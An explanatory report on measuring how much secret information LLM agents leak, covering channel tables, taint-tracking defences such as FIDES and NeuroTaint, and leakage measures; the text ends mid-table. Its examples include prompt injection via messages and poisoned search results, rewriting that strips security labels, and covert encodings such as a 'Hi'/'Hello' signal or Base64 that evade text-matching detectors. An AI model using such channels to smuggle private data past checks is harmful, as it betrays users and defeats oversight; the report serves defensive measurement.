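# Measuring how much secret information an LLM agent leaks after transforming its inputs

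## Agents, secrets and information channels

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much a system's visible behaviour reveals about the data it processes. Researchers developed it for conventional software such as password checkers and electronic voting protocols, where some disclosure is unavoidable and the aim is to keep it small. In 2025 and 2026 several groups began to apply the theory to agents that run on large language models (LLMs). Such an agent may read a person's mail, calendar and medical letters, then write summaries, make bookings or send messages to strangers. Its outputs can depend on the private data without repeating a word of it, and the theory quantifies this dependence.

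### How an LLM agent works

A language model operates on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. According to *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), the model looks up a list of numbers (an embedding) for every input token, combines these into a hidden state, and computes from the hidden state one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into the next-token distribution, which gives each token's probability of coming next. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 draws. The input therefore determines a probability distribution over replies, and two runs on the same input can produce different replies.

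The prompt is the model's input text, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one call to the model can handle. "Context" can also mean the text currently in that window. In an agent, this text comes from many sources. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the prompt of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Before the user's first message, it contains a system message, tool definitions, rules about file permissions and a description of the working folder, often along with standing instructions from the developer and the user. Private documents are added to the context when the agent fetches them. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) points out that system and user instructions reach the model as plain text in one channel, separated only by special tokens. Training encourages the model to prioritize the system's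 instructions, but no hard boundary enforces this. A password in the system prompt is therefore part of the input to every reply, including replies to unrelated questions.

A model only produces text, so it acts by emitting a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies parameters, for example a calendar search with a date. The program around the model runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and that Codex sends the earlier conversation along with each new turn. Once the history passes a certain length, the program replaces it with a condensed version. A number that entered at the third step can still influence the fortieth, even if the original text is gone.

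Many agents also keep a memory outside the context window and load parts of it back later. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a test case in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast. Three days later, in a new session, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it in the report. A log of the second session alone would not show how the forecast first reached the agent.

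Private data can also be stored in the model's weights if the training text contained it, but memorised training data is outside the subject of this report. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) defines training data extraction as the partial or full reconstruction of training samples by interacting with a trained model. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) treats memorisation as the traditional concern of LLM privacy research, and disclosure during use as a further risk that agents make acute. An experimenter can test how outputs depend on a value in the context by changing the value and running the model again, whereas the same test for a value in the training data would require retraining the model.

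### Sources, sinks, secrets and observers

Security researchers describe how data moves through a program in terms of sources and sinks. Cai and colleagues define a source as any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content, such as a web search or an inbox, and a sink as any tool whose use may affect security, such as sending an email or executing code. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which uses the terms in much the same way, an attacker needs both a source through which to influence the agent and a sink that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

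Both definitions focus on manipulation. For leakage, the relevant source is where protected data enters the agent, so "source" here covers both protected and untrusted data. An inbox usually holds both the user's secrets and messages from strangers. (The vocabulary varies widely between fields. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that the same retrieved passage counts as evidence in attribution research, context in retrieval research and a taint source in security, where a taint label marks data by its origin.) A sink here is any point where the agent's output takes effect or becomes visible, such as the final message, a web request, a changed file or a calendar invitation.

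The observer is anyone who sees the output at a sink and tries to infer the secret from it. The observer need not have attacked anything and may just be the recipient of an email. Leakage depends on what the observer sees, so the definition has to specify this. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), the observer sees only the sampled text, not token probabilities or the model's internals. An observer who also had access to either could extract at least as much, so the paper's measurements are lower bounds for that case.

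Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, define a secret as something whose value the observer knows only as a probability distribution over a finite set of possible values. This distribution, called the prior, can come from the procedure that generated the secret, as with a random code, or from general knowledge about people, such as that a young person is likely to be at a popular bar on a Saturday night. The posterior is the observer's distribution after seeing the output, and leakage is the change from prior to posterior. Only the probabilities matter, so adding a thousand zeroes to the front of a password doesn't make it more secret if the observer expects them. Likewise, a secret with one overwhelmingly likely value is badly protected even before the agent produces any output.

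Much of what people want to keep private, such as the contents of a medical letter, has no obvious list of alternative values. The analyst has to choose the alternatives, say "the patient has diabetes" and "the patient does not have diabetes", and any resulting measurement applies only to that choice, not to the whole letter.

### The channel table

Fairoze and colleagues describe an LLM as a function that takes a prompt and a context and returns a probability distribution over responses. This function becomes a channel from the secret to the output when everything except the secret is fixed, which means the model version, the instructions, the user's request, the sampling settings and any other tool output. The channel can be written as a table with one row per secret value and one column per output. Each entry is the probability of that output given that secret, so every row adds up to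 1.

In an invented example, a colleague asks a manager's assistant for a meeting on Friday. The manager's calendar for that day shows either a dental appointment, a job interview at another company, or the last day of a week's holiday. The assistant declines without giving a reason and offers a date either earlier that week or in the following week. The colleague's prior is 50% for the dental appointment and 25% for each of the others.

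| Friday's entry | Prior | Chance of "earlier" | Chance of "next week" | Posterior after "earlier" | Posterior after "next week" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Interview | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Holiday | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The two middle columns of chances are the channel. Bayes' rule turns them into the posteriors, in steps that Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, set out for channels in general. Suppose the reply offers next week. Multiply each prior by the chance of that reply: 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the dentist, 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the interview and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the holiday. These are joint probabilities, and their sum, 0.375, is the overall probability that the reply offers next week. Dividing each joint probability by the sum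 gives the posterior. In symbols, with π for the prior and C for the channel table,

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{\pi_x \, C_{x,y}}{\sum_{x'} \pi_{x'} \, C_{x',y}}.$$

The colleague's best guess has moved from the dentist to the holiday, and the probability they assign to the interview has risen from 25% to 33%, although the reply mentions none of the three. The table is simplified, since a real colleague would also see the wording of the reply. Merging many possible replies into two columns can hide leakage but cannot create any when averaged over the outputs.

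A single output can reveal far more than the average output does. Alvim and colleagues give an example of a channel with three secret values and four outputs, in which one output occurs for only one of the values. Under a uniform prior, that output has probability 1/12, and an observer who sees it knows the secret.

How much an attacker learns depends as much on the prior as on the table. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, consider a password that is A, B or C, and an attacker who gives A a probability of 98% and the other two 1% each. If the attacker tries A and the program accepts it, the attacker's belief barely changes. If the program rejects it, the posterior is 0 for A and 50% each for B and C, a drastic change even though the two-column table is the same. The rejection leaves the attacker less certain but better informed, which suggests that "reduction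 in uncertainty" needs care as a measure.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the channel, which Alvim and colleagues call a typical assumption in the field. It is fairly realistic for a commercial LLM, though it might seem too generous to the observer when the algorithm is secret. In experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, the attacker queries the same public model with made-up contexts and secrets, and learns from the replies how outputs vary with the secret. The attacker does not need the victim's exact system prompt, because a decoder (a model that predicts the secret from the outputs) trained under one confidentiality instruction also worked under others.

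Holding the prompt fixed is the more delicate step, because the table changes with a different request, a new model version or a hostile email in the inbox. A leakage figure for one prompt therefore gives no information by itself about the leakage for another, so a guarantee for an agent has to cover every request that the observer could send or cause.

### A two-digit code and a nine-digit number

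A recurring example is an assistant that has a two-digit access code in its context and an instruction never to reveal it. The assistant answers ordinary requests, such as drafting an invitation, suggesting a recipe or planning a week of exercise. The code is equally likely to be any of the 100 values from 00 to 99. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the remaining probability in half. The base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.64, so the observer starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty about the code. If a reply revealed only that the code is even, 50 equally likely values would remain, leaving 5.64 bits of uncertainty.

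Fairoze and colleagues ran a real experiment similar to this example. They gave eight proprietary models random numbers to protect, including two-digit ones, and then sent unrelated, harmless requests. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, all eight models refused in every one of 160 attempts. In the channel's table, that result covers only the rows for the request "tell me the code". It doesn't show whether the 100 rows for a recipe request are the same.

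Nobody can check this by writing the table out, because it needs a column for every possible reply, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10<sup>250</sup> possible replies of just 50 tokens. The leakage has to be bounded by other means or estimated from samples. Switching off the randomness does not help the defender much. If the software always picks the most probable token, each row has a single 1 and zeroes elsewhere, but the 1 may be in different columns for different codes, and then one reply can distinguish those codes with certainty.

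For larger cases the secret will be a nine-digit number with a billion equally likely values, or about 29.9 bits. US Social Security numbers have this length, and Fairoze and colleagues used one as the target in an attack on a realistic personal agent. The authorities never issue some combinations, so a real Social Security number carries slightly less than 29.9 bits. With a secret this large, an experimenter can't run an assistant many times for every possible value, as they could with 100 codes.

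### Whether, how much, and with what permission

Noninterference is the classical standard for whether an agent reveals any information about a secret to an observer. Each output must have the same probability whatever the secret is, so all rows of the channel table must be identical. Even a password checker fails this test, because its answer has to depend on the password. The standard is even more restrictive in practice for LLMs. Štorek and colleagues argue that any token may weakly affect any later token, so an analysis that allows no information flow either blocks nearly everything or requires an infeasible amount of computation.

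Whether an agent may disclose information is a separate question from how much it discloses. Much recent work on agents and privacy judges permission by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy consists in the appropriate flow of information. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the principle under which it is transferred. All five must conform to the norms of the context. *Capable but Careless* (2026) applies the theory to agents that operate a computer, and scores whether the information they disclose during a task is appropriate to the situation. Appropriateness depends little on the amount of information. A tax authority may properly receive a Social Security number, which carries 29.9 bits, but an employer has no claim to the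 result of an HIV test, which carries at most one bit.

The question here is how much information flows. Clarkson and colleagues say a typical answer has the form "at most k bits leak per execution of the program", and recommend this kind of answer for systems that cannot do their job without leaking something. An assistant with private data in its context is such a system. Someone must still judge whether a leak is permitted, and the measurement partly depends on that judgement, because it requires deciding which value is the secret and who is an observer.

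## Why text matching misses leaks and blanket labels overstate them

Security engineers used taint tracking to follow private data through software long before LLM agents existed. It attaches a label to data as it enters a program, carries the label through every computation, and checks it before anything leaves. Several defences for agents borrow this method. It doesn't require measuring how much private information the labelled data contains, which is convenient in ordinary programs but a problem in agents.

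### Taint tracking in ordinary programs

A payroll program might read an employee's salary from a file, multiply it by twelve, put the result into a sentence and email the sentence. The file is the source, so the salary is labelled "private" when the program reads it. The product is also private because it is computed from the salary, and so is the sentence that contains it. A greeting built only from the recipient's first name stays unlabelled. The email function, which is the sink, compares the sentence's label with what the recipient may see and stops the message.

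When an operation combines several labelled inputs, the output's label includes the restrictions of every input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which labels are lists of permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both.

Programs can also disclose data without copying it. Suppose the payroll program sends newsletter A to anyone who earns over 100,000 and newsletter B to everyone else. Neither newsletter contains the salary, but anyone who sees which one a person received learns whether that person earns over 100,000. This is an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of copied or computed data. Trackers can handle implicit flows by also labeling the program's current position with the label of every condition the program has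 branched on. *SPA* (2026) applies this rule to agents that write out a plan before acting. A verifier gives every step inside a branch of the plan the label of the branch's condition, and rejects any step whose label violates the policy of the tool it uses.

All of this requires knowing what each operation does. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that operations in ordinary code have well-defined meanings, so an analyst can hard-code a labelling rule for each. For a library function whose code is unavailable, the analyst can write a data-flow summary, which lists the inputs that can reach the output. The analyst can do neither for a model call, because the transformation happens in the model's weights and no line of code shows which part of the prompt affected the output.

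*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the established analysis tools CodeQL and Semgrep treat the text a model returns as opaque and never mark it as tainted, so they miss every flow that passes through the model. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker exploits a vulnerability in the personal assistant OpenClaw by sending a message containing a command that prints the system's password file. The attack works only if the model turns the message into a tool call, and the source code doesn't show whether it will.

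### One private sentence, rewritten

One shortcut for detecting leaks is to compare the model's output with the secret, ignoring the model itself. The simplest comparison checks for an exact character match. A more tolerant one uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is close to 1 when the passages mean nearly the same thing and usually much lower when they are unrelated.

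In this invented example, a manager's calendar contains the private sentence "Anna Keller has a job interview at Norbank on Friday". The table gives the expected results for five versions of the sentence.

| Version | What the assistant writes | Exact match | Embedding similarity | A human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The sentence itself | Detects it | Very high | Learns everything |
| Paraphrase | "On Friday, Ms Keller is seeing Norbank about a position." | Misses the sentence, detects the name "Norbank" | High | Learns everything |
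| Summary | "Keller wants to change employers." | Misses it | Uncertain | Learns the sensitive part, but not the bank or the day |
| Translation | "Keller möchte den Arbeitgeber wechseln." | Misses it | Depends on how well the embedding model handles German | Learns as much as from the summary, given some German |
| Re-encoding | "aW50ZXJ2aWV3" | Misses it | Very low | Learns nothing until a decoder turns it into "interview" |

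The last row uses Base64, a standard way of writing data in letters and digits, and a detector could be built to look for it. A private code is harder to detect. If the sender and receiver have agreed that an email opens with "Hi" when there is an interview and "Hello" when there isn't, even a careful reader who doesn't know the code sees an ordinary email.

Text matching would still catch many everyday flows. Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 pairs of an input and a model output from real Python applications, and had three LLMs classify what became of each input. About a third of the inputs had a phrase copied verbatim into the output, 13.6% were paraphrased, 3.2% were translated, and 10.3% were reduced to a category label. Many inputs received more than one classification. On a scale from complete preservation to no trace, reducing a product review to the score "4" sits one step above no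 trace. Matching would miss this flow because the score shares no text with the review it depends on.

Rewriting can also defeat labels that rely on keywords. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for a rewrite that strips security labels from a text but preserves its meaning. In the paper's example, a note about an authentication bug in "Project Titan" becomes "Improved login security" after two rewrites, and a rule that looks for the project's name no longer matches. But many companies improve their login security, so a stranger who reads only those three words learns almost nothing about Titan. The keyword rule can't distinguish a rewrite that hid the secret from one that removed it.

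Matching also produces false alarms. If the secret is the code 47, an exact match flags any recipe that calls for 47 grams of sugar. A sentence saying that Keller has no interview at Norbank would probably score as very similar to the original.

A leak may also leave no matching text. Suppose a colleague again asks for a meeting on Friday. The assistant calls the booking tool if Keller's day is free, or a tool that puts the request on hold if it finds the interview. Both calls have the same parameters, the colleague's name and the date, but the colleague can infer something from whether an invitation arrives. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues distinguish content derived from a source from influence on a decision. Comparing texts can detect only derived content.

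### Labelling everything

The cautious alternative is to assume that the model used everything it was given. Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, make this assumption in the framework behind FIDES, their planner for agents. A planner is the part of the agent that decides, after each message, whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Their basic planner with taint tracking is the simplest case. Each message in the conversation has a label, and the user's request normally counts as trusted and public. A tool's result takes the labels of the call and of all the data the tool read. When the planner queries the model, the response takes the combined label of the whole conversation,

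$$\ell(\text{response}) = \ell(m_1) \sqcup \ell(m_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(m_n),$$

where the symbol ⊔ stands for the most restrictive combination of two labels. (The tool definitions count as input as well, but the planner labels them public and trusted.) Before a tool call runs, a policy engine compares its labels with the rules for that tool.

Blanket labelling never misses a flow from the context into the text of a response. Apart from memorised training data, the model can get a private value only from its context. So if a response depends on the calendar entry, the entry was in the context and its label is on the response. This holds however the model transforms the text, including with Base64 or a private code. But the labels must be correct at the source. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, and acknowledge that someone may have shared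 it more widely.

Costa and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee for the whole agent, called explicit secrecy. It means that for any given sequence of steps, the data that reaches public places is the same whatever the secret is. It doesn't cover what an observer infers from which sequence took place. In the meeting example, an observer can learn something from the invitation's absence, which no policy check examines. They considered the stricter standard of noninterference but judged it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects once the agent had called a tool that may read confidential data.

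Blanket labelling assumes that the model uses everything it reads. This causes label creep, the spread of labels to data that did not depend on the labelled input. Once the assistant has read the calendar, everything it writes in that conversation is labelled private, including a pancake recipe. The conversation's label can only become more restrictive. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12–14% of inputs at real call sites never reach the output, but blanket labelling passes on their labels anyway.

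Costa and colleagues measured how policy checks based on such labels affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, using GPT-4o and no attacks. When they switched on the checks, the share of tasks that the basic planner completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack and from 75.0% to 37.0% in office work. The share didn't fall for travel tasks, because the policies allowed many of the tools they need even after the agent had read untrusted text. The blocked tasks that the paper describes failed because of "untrusted" labels rather than "private" ones, so the figures give little evidence about confidentiality in particular, but both kinds of label spread by the same rule.

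FIDES reduces the creep by keeping data away from the model. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation has so far, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading them, a second model without access to tools does so and puts its answer in a new variable. The answer can be restricted to a format such as yes or no, which carries at most one bit. With the checks on, FIDES completed 59.0% of the office tasks, 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. On travel tasks it completed 41.0%, compared with 73.0% for the basic planner, because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

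Neither version measures how much a reply leaks. If the calendar was in the context, a reply that quotes all of it and a reply with a pancake recipe carry the same label. The restricted formats of FIDES come closest, since they rank a yes-or-no answer below free text, but a rank doesn't measure how much of the available capacity a given reply used.

### Attempts to narrow the labels

Siddiqui and colleagues made an early attempt to drop labels that the answer doesn't need. Their method first runs the model on the full set of documents C and keeps the answer y. It then takes a more permissive label L′, removes every document that this label doesn't allow, and computes how probable the same answer would be with the documents that remain. It accepts the new label if

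$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_{|L'}) \le \lambda,$$

where x is the user's prompt, C<sub>|L′</sub> is the reduced set of documents, λ is a chosen tolerance, and U is the negative perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the answer's tokens. Finally, the method throws the first answer away, runs the model again on the reduced set, and releases the new answer with the new label.

The second run makes the method safe because the released text comes only from permitted documents, even if a removed document contained a hostile instruction. A wrong estimate in the comparison step may produce a worse answer, but it doesn't change which documents the text comes from. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the choice of label, which depends on the private documents. If the system releases an answer when a private document made no difference and withholds it otherwise, an observer who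 sees the answer can infer that the document made no difference. With two possible labels, this leaks at most one bit per query, but an observer who can send many queries could collect that information repeatedly.

The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. On invented personal records, with 14 documents per question and about 16,000 possible combinations of them, the method found exactly the right sets of documents in 86% of cases. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right answer in at most 13%. News articles were harder. Blanket labelling was too strict for 647 of 3,465 questions, and with the smaller model, the method found a better label for 57% of these. However, 23% of the labels it relaxed were too permissive. In 20 agent conversations where a better label existed, the method found it in 17 to 19. The method requires extra model calls. It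 needs few when there are only two labels, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also cancel the benefit by planting distracting text that keeps the label strict.

Several groups have since looked for more efficient or more accurate ways to decide which inputs matter. Costa and colleagues describe RTBAS, a 2025 system by Zhong and colleagues that builds on the idea and selects the relevant inputs using the model's attention or another LLM. *Sightline* also uses attention, and adds a calibrated limit on how often it misses a flow. PRISM, which Xu and colleagues built on their classification of inputs and outputs, needs no access to the model. Its LLM labellers read each input alongside the output, and it drops an input if the model ignored it, refused the request, or lacked the context or tools to use it.

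The PRISM experiments compared blanket labelling with a narrower method. In 62 Python files, reviewers examined 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous sink, and judged that attacker-controlled text could travel from one to the other in 110 of them. Blanket labelling flags every pair, so its recall (the share of real flows found) is 100%, but its precision (the share of alarms that are right) is only 31.2%. Many of the false alarms have nothing to do with the model, since the surrounding code may never pass its output to the sink. Combining PRISM with an analysis of that code raised precision to 70–74% but lowered recall to 88–94%, which means it missed 6–12% of the real flows.

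PRISM's list of harmless cases is also too broad for secrets. A refusal can depend on the secret if the assistant refuses for some values and not others. The researchers found that one system prompt their labellers had marked as ignored had shaped the style of the output.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes label propagation through LLMs as an open problem, where the only safe assumption is that the output carries the union of all input labels.

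### NeuroTaint and its benchmark

NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, audits an agent's log after the run instead of labeling data during it. It combines text matching with a test for influence.

NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph with one node per tool call and edges that record where each piece of data came from. When the agent writes data to memory, NeuroTaint stores the data's labels with it and restores them on retrieval, even in a later session, as the stored revenue forecast example requires. The graph only identifies candidate sources, whose data could have reached a given sink.

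A similarity tracker then compares each candidate with the parameters of the call at the sink. It first looks for a random identifier that NeuroTaint inserted into the source text. If that fails, it computes the longest common subsequence of the two texts (the longest series of elements that appear in both in the same order), divides its length by that of the shorter text, and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.15. It then checks embedding similarity, normally with a threshold of 0.60. Finally, it splits the source into chunks and compares those, because one planted paragraph barely affects the embedding of a long web page.

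If the earlier checks find nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source's text with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and asks an LLM judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the judge answers no, NeuroTaint reports an influence. Going by the published prompt, the judge predicts what the agent would do, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent. The judge also gives a confidence score, which Cai and colleagues caution is not a calibrated probability.

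TaintBench, built to evaluate NeuroTaint, has 400 scenarios on 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of them, text from a source is meant to reach or influence the sink. NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, for an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.928. The FIDES baseline had an F1 score of 0.522. The gap was widest when data passed between sessions or agents, where NeuroTaint detected 28 of 30 flows and FIDES detected 5. Of 40 cases in which a source only influenced the agent's action, NeuroTaint detected 37 and FIDES detected 17.

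These figures support the claim that an auditor can recover many rewritten flows from logs, but they are much weaker evidence about FIDES. Cai and colleagues designed TaintBench around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint has components for. On two existing benchmarks, which score unsafe actions, the two systems perform about equally (0.994 against 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent, 0.760 each on ToolEmu). Half of TaintBench's 400 scenarios are positive, so a detector that flagged all of them would score 0.667, well above the baseline. The baseline missed 6 of the 15 cases in which a planted identifier reached the sink verbatim, and it raised no alarms on four of the frameworks. A planner that labels everything in its context would be unlikely to miss a verbatim copy within one session, so the experiment seems to have tested a simple rule about known paths between tools rather than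 the labelling described above.

FIDES is also designed for a different purpose, deciding whether a call may go ahead. A call that passes web text into a report deserves a check whether or not the text contains anything harmful. TaintBench counts such an alarm as false if the scenario's designers intended no flow. Of the baseline's 106 false alarms, 94 came from the ordinary control scenarios.

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 of the benchmark's control scenarios in which the output resembles the source only because both are about the same topic. Its overall precision stayed high because such cases are rare in the benchmark. The set-up also applies a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 under what the paper calls "safe-control policies". If these policies apply to the control scenarios, the stricter threshold made it easier for NeuroTaint to correctly report "no flow" in them.

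Recall is also hard to interpret. It dropped to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini, the agent used in the main runs. This was partly because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink, while the fixed labels still counted those scenarios as positive. In the paper's example of pure influence, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to upload the agent's findings to an attacker's web address. That address appears in both the search result and the resulting call, although the example is meant to show a call with no trace of its source.

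### Similarity and information

The 14 false alarms over a shared topic illustrate a general limit of similarity scores. A similarity score compares one output with one secret, but leakage depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. Suppose an assistant answers every request with "The code is 47", whatever the code is. When the code happens to be 47, an exact-match test counts the reply as a leak. But all 100 rows of the channel table are identical, so someone who knows how the assistant behaves learns nothing about the code from the reply.

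NeuroTaint's counterfactual test comes closer to a comparison of rows, but it compares the real source with a single neutral alternative and returns only yes or no. It returns yes whether a reply discloses the whole code or only whether the code is even. Štorek and colleagues argue that agents need a measure of how much information about an input is observable in the output, so that a policy can tolerate small flows and stop large ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly proposes replacing hard labels with graded ones that quantify how much information an output carries about each labelled input.

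Similarity can't measure leakage, because it can rank two leaks in the wrong order. Suppose an assistant picks a wrong code at random and writes "The code is not 12". The sentence closely resembles the secret, but it leaves 99 of the 100 equally likely values and so reveals only 0.014 bits. Another assistant opens its emails with "Hi" when the code is even and "Hello" when it is odd. The greeting has no similarity to the secret, but it reveals a full bit, about seventy times as much.

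## Leakage measures and how they disagree

The values of 0.014 bits and one bit for the two assistants are mutual information, the measure that most early work on quantitative information flow used. Researchers have since added other measures, because mutual information can be low for an agent that occasionally reveals its whole secret. The measures differ in what counts as success for the observer, and they can rank two agents in opposite orders.

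Two hypothetical agents hold the two-digit access code, with all 100 values equally likely. Agent A always reveals only the first digit. Agent B reveals the whole code in one run out of ten, chosen at random, and otherwise writes text that doesn't depend on the code. The observer knows how both agents behave and can tell whether B's output contains the code.

### Mutual information

Mutual information builds on Shannon entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For a secret X whose values have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

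$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

When all values are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of their number, hence the 6.64 bits for the code. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains after the observer sees the output Y, averaged over the outputs. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

It is the number of bits of uncertainty that the output removes on average.

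Agent A's output leaves ten codes equally likely, so 3.32 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 6.64 − 3.32 = 3.32 bits. Agent B's output leaves no uncertainty in a tenth of the runs and all 6.64 bits in the others. The average is 0.9 × 6.64 = 5.98 bits, so the mutual information is 0.66 bits. By this measure, A leaks five times as much as B.

Mutual information is zero exactly when the output is independent of the secret, so zero means noninterference. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) calls a result of this kind only a sanity check, because it doesn't establish that differences between nonzero values matter for security. Smith's counterexample compares two programs, applied here to a random 32-bit number. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last five bits. The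 first has lower mutual information, 4.17 bits compared with 5, but an observer can guess the number from its output at least one time in eight, compared with about one time in 134 million for the second.

Mutual information does give some guarantee about guessing. Fano's inequality, a classical result, says that an observer with one guess must be wrong with probability at least

$$P_{\text{error}} \ge \frac{H(X \mid Y) - 1}{\log_2(|X| - 1)},$$

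where |X| is the number of possible values. For Agent A this gives an error of at least 35%, so the observer guesses the code at most 65% of the time. For Agent B the limit is 25%. Both limits are correct but loose, since the true figures are 10% and 10.9%, and they put the two agents in the wrong order. Smith shows that nobody can tighten the inequality much in general, because the program that prints multiples of 8 comes close to it.

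An observer who can try codes until one works has a better reason to prefer Agent A. Finding the code takes 50.5 tries on average without any output, 5.5 with A's output, and 45.6 with B's. But Smith points out that the expected number of guesses can be huge even when the first guess has a good chance of success.

### Guessing in one try

Smith proposed measuring that chance directly. The Bayes vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, which is the best an observer can do with one guess. After the output, the observer guesses the most likely value in the posterior, and averaging over outputs gives the posterior vulnerability:

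$$V(X) = \max_x p(x), \qquad V(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y) \max_x p(x \mid y).$$

Both are probabilities. Min-entropy leakage turns their ratio into bits,

$$L = \log_2 \frac{V(X \mid Y)}{V(X)},$$

so every additional bit doubles the observer's chance of being right.

Before seeing any output, the observer has a 1% chance of guessing the secret. Agent A raises this to 10%, a factor of 10, so its min-entropy leakage is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32 bits. With Agent B, the observer is certain in a tenth of the runs and has a 1% chance in the rest, so the posterior vulnerability is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. That is a factor of 10.9, or 3.45 bits, so B leaks slightly more than A by this measure. B has low mutual information because nine runs in ten leave the observer's uncertainty unchanged, but high min-entropy leakage because a guess in the remaining run is 100 times as likely to succeed as a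 blind guess.

Min-entropy leakage can also miss differences that mutual information captures. Smith proves that if an agent behaves deterministically and all secret values are equally likely, min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, however unevenly those outputs divide the values. An agent that answers "Is the code 47?" therefore leaks one bit, the same as an agent that answers "Is the code even?", although their mutual information is 0.08 bits and 1 bit respectively. The difference matters when the observer can ask more than one question. Six questions about single codes can sort the 100 values into at most seven groups, which gives a 7% chance of guessing the code, while six questions that each halve the remaining values can produce 64 groups and a 64% chance. Smith saw this as a concern about how min-entropy leakage behaves over sequences of tests.

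A ratio also doesn't show how likely the observer is to guess the secret. Ten bits of min-entropy leakage about the nine-digit number raise the observer's chance from one in a billion to about one in a million, which may be tolerable, whereas 6.64 bits about the two-digit code reveal it completely. *Bayes Security* (2020) instead takes the ratio of the observer's error probabilities, and notes that the two kinds of ratio behave very differently. The error probability falls from 99% to 90% for Agent A and 89.1% for Agent B, a reduction of about a tenth, while the chance of success rises from 1% to 10% and 10.9%, at least a tenfold increase. A defender should ask for the vulnerabilities as well as the leakage in bits.

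### Gain functions and several guesses

One exact guess is only one of the things an observer might want. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage to cover others, such as guessing a nearby value, a part or property of the secret, or the secret within several tries. The analyst lists the actions w that the observer can take and assigns a gain g(w, x) to each action for each true value x. The g-vulnerability is the expected gain of the best action,

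$$V_g(X) = \max_w \sum_x p(x)\, g(w,x),$$

and the posterior version V<sub>g</sub>(X|Y) again averages over outputs. The leakage is either the base-2 logarithm of their ratio, in bits, or their difference, in whatever unit the gain has. If the actions are single guesses and only an exact match earns a gain of 1, g-vulnerability is Bayes vulnerability.

For an observer with three guesses, an action is a set of three codes, and the gain is 1 if the set contains the right one. Blind guessing succeeds 3% of the time. After seeing Agent A's output, the observer tries three of the ten remaining codes and succeeds 30% of the time, which is still an increase by a factor of 10, or 3.32 bits. With Agent B, the success rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127, an increase by a factor of 4.23, or 2.08 bits.

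| Guesses allowed | Success with no output | Success after A | Success after B | Leakage of A | Leakage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 3.32 bits | 3.45 bits |
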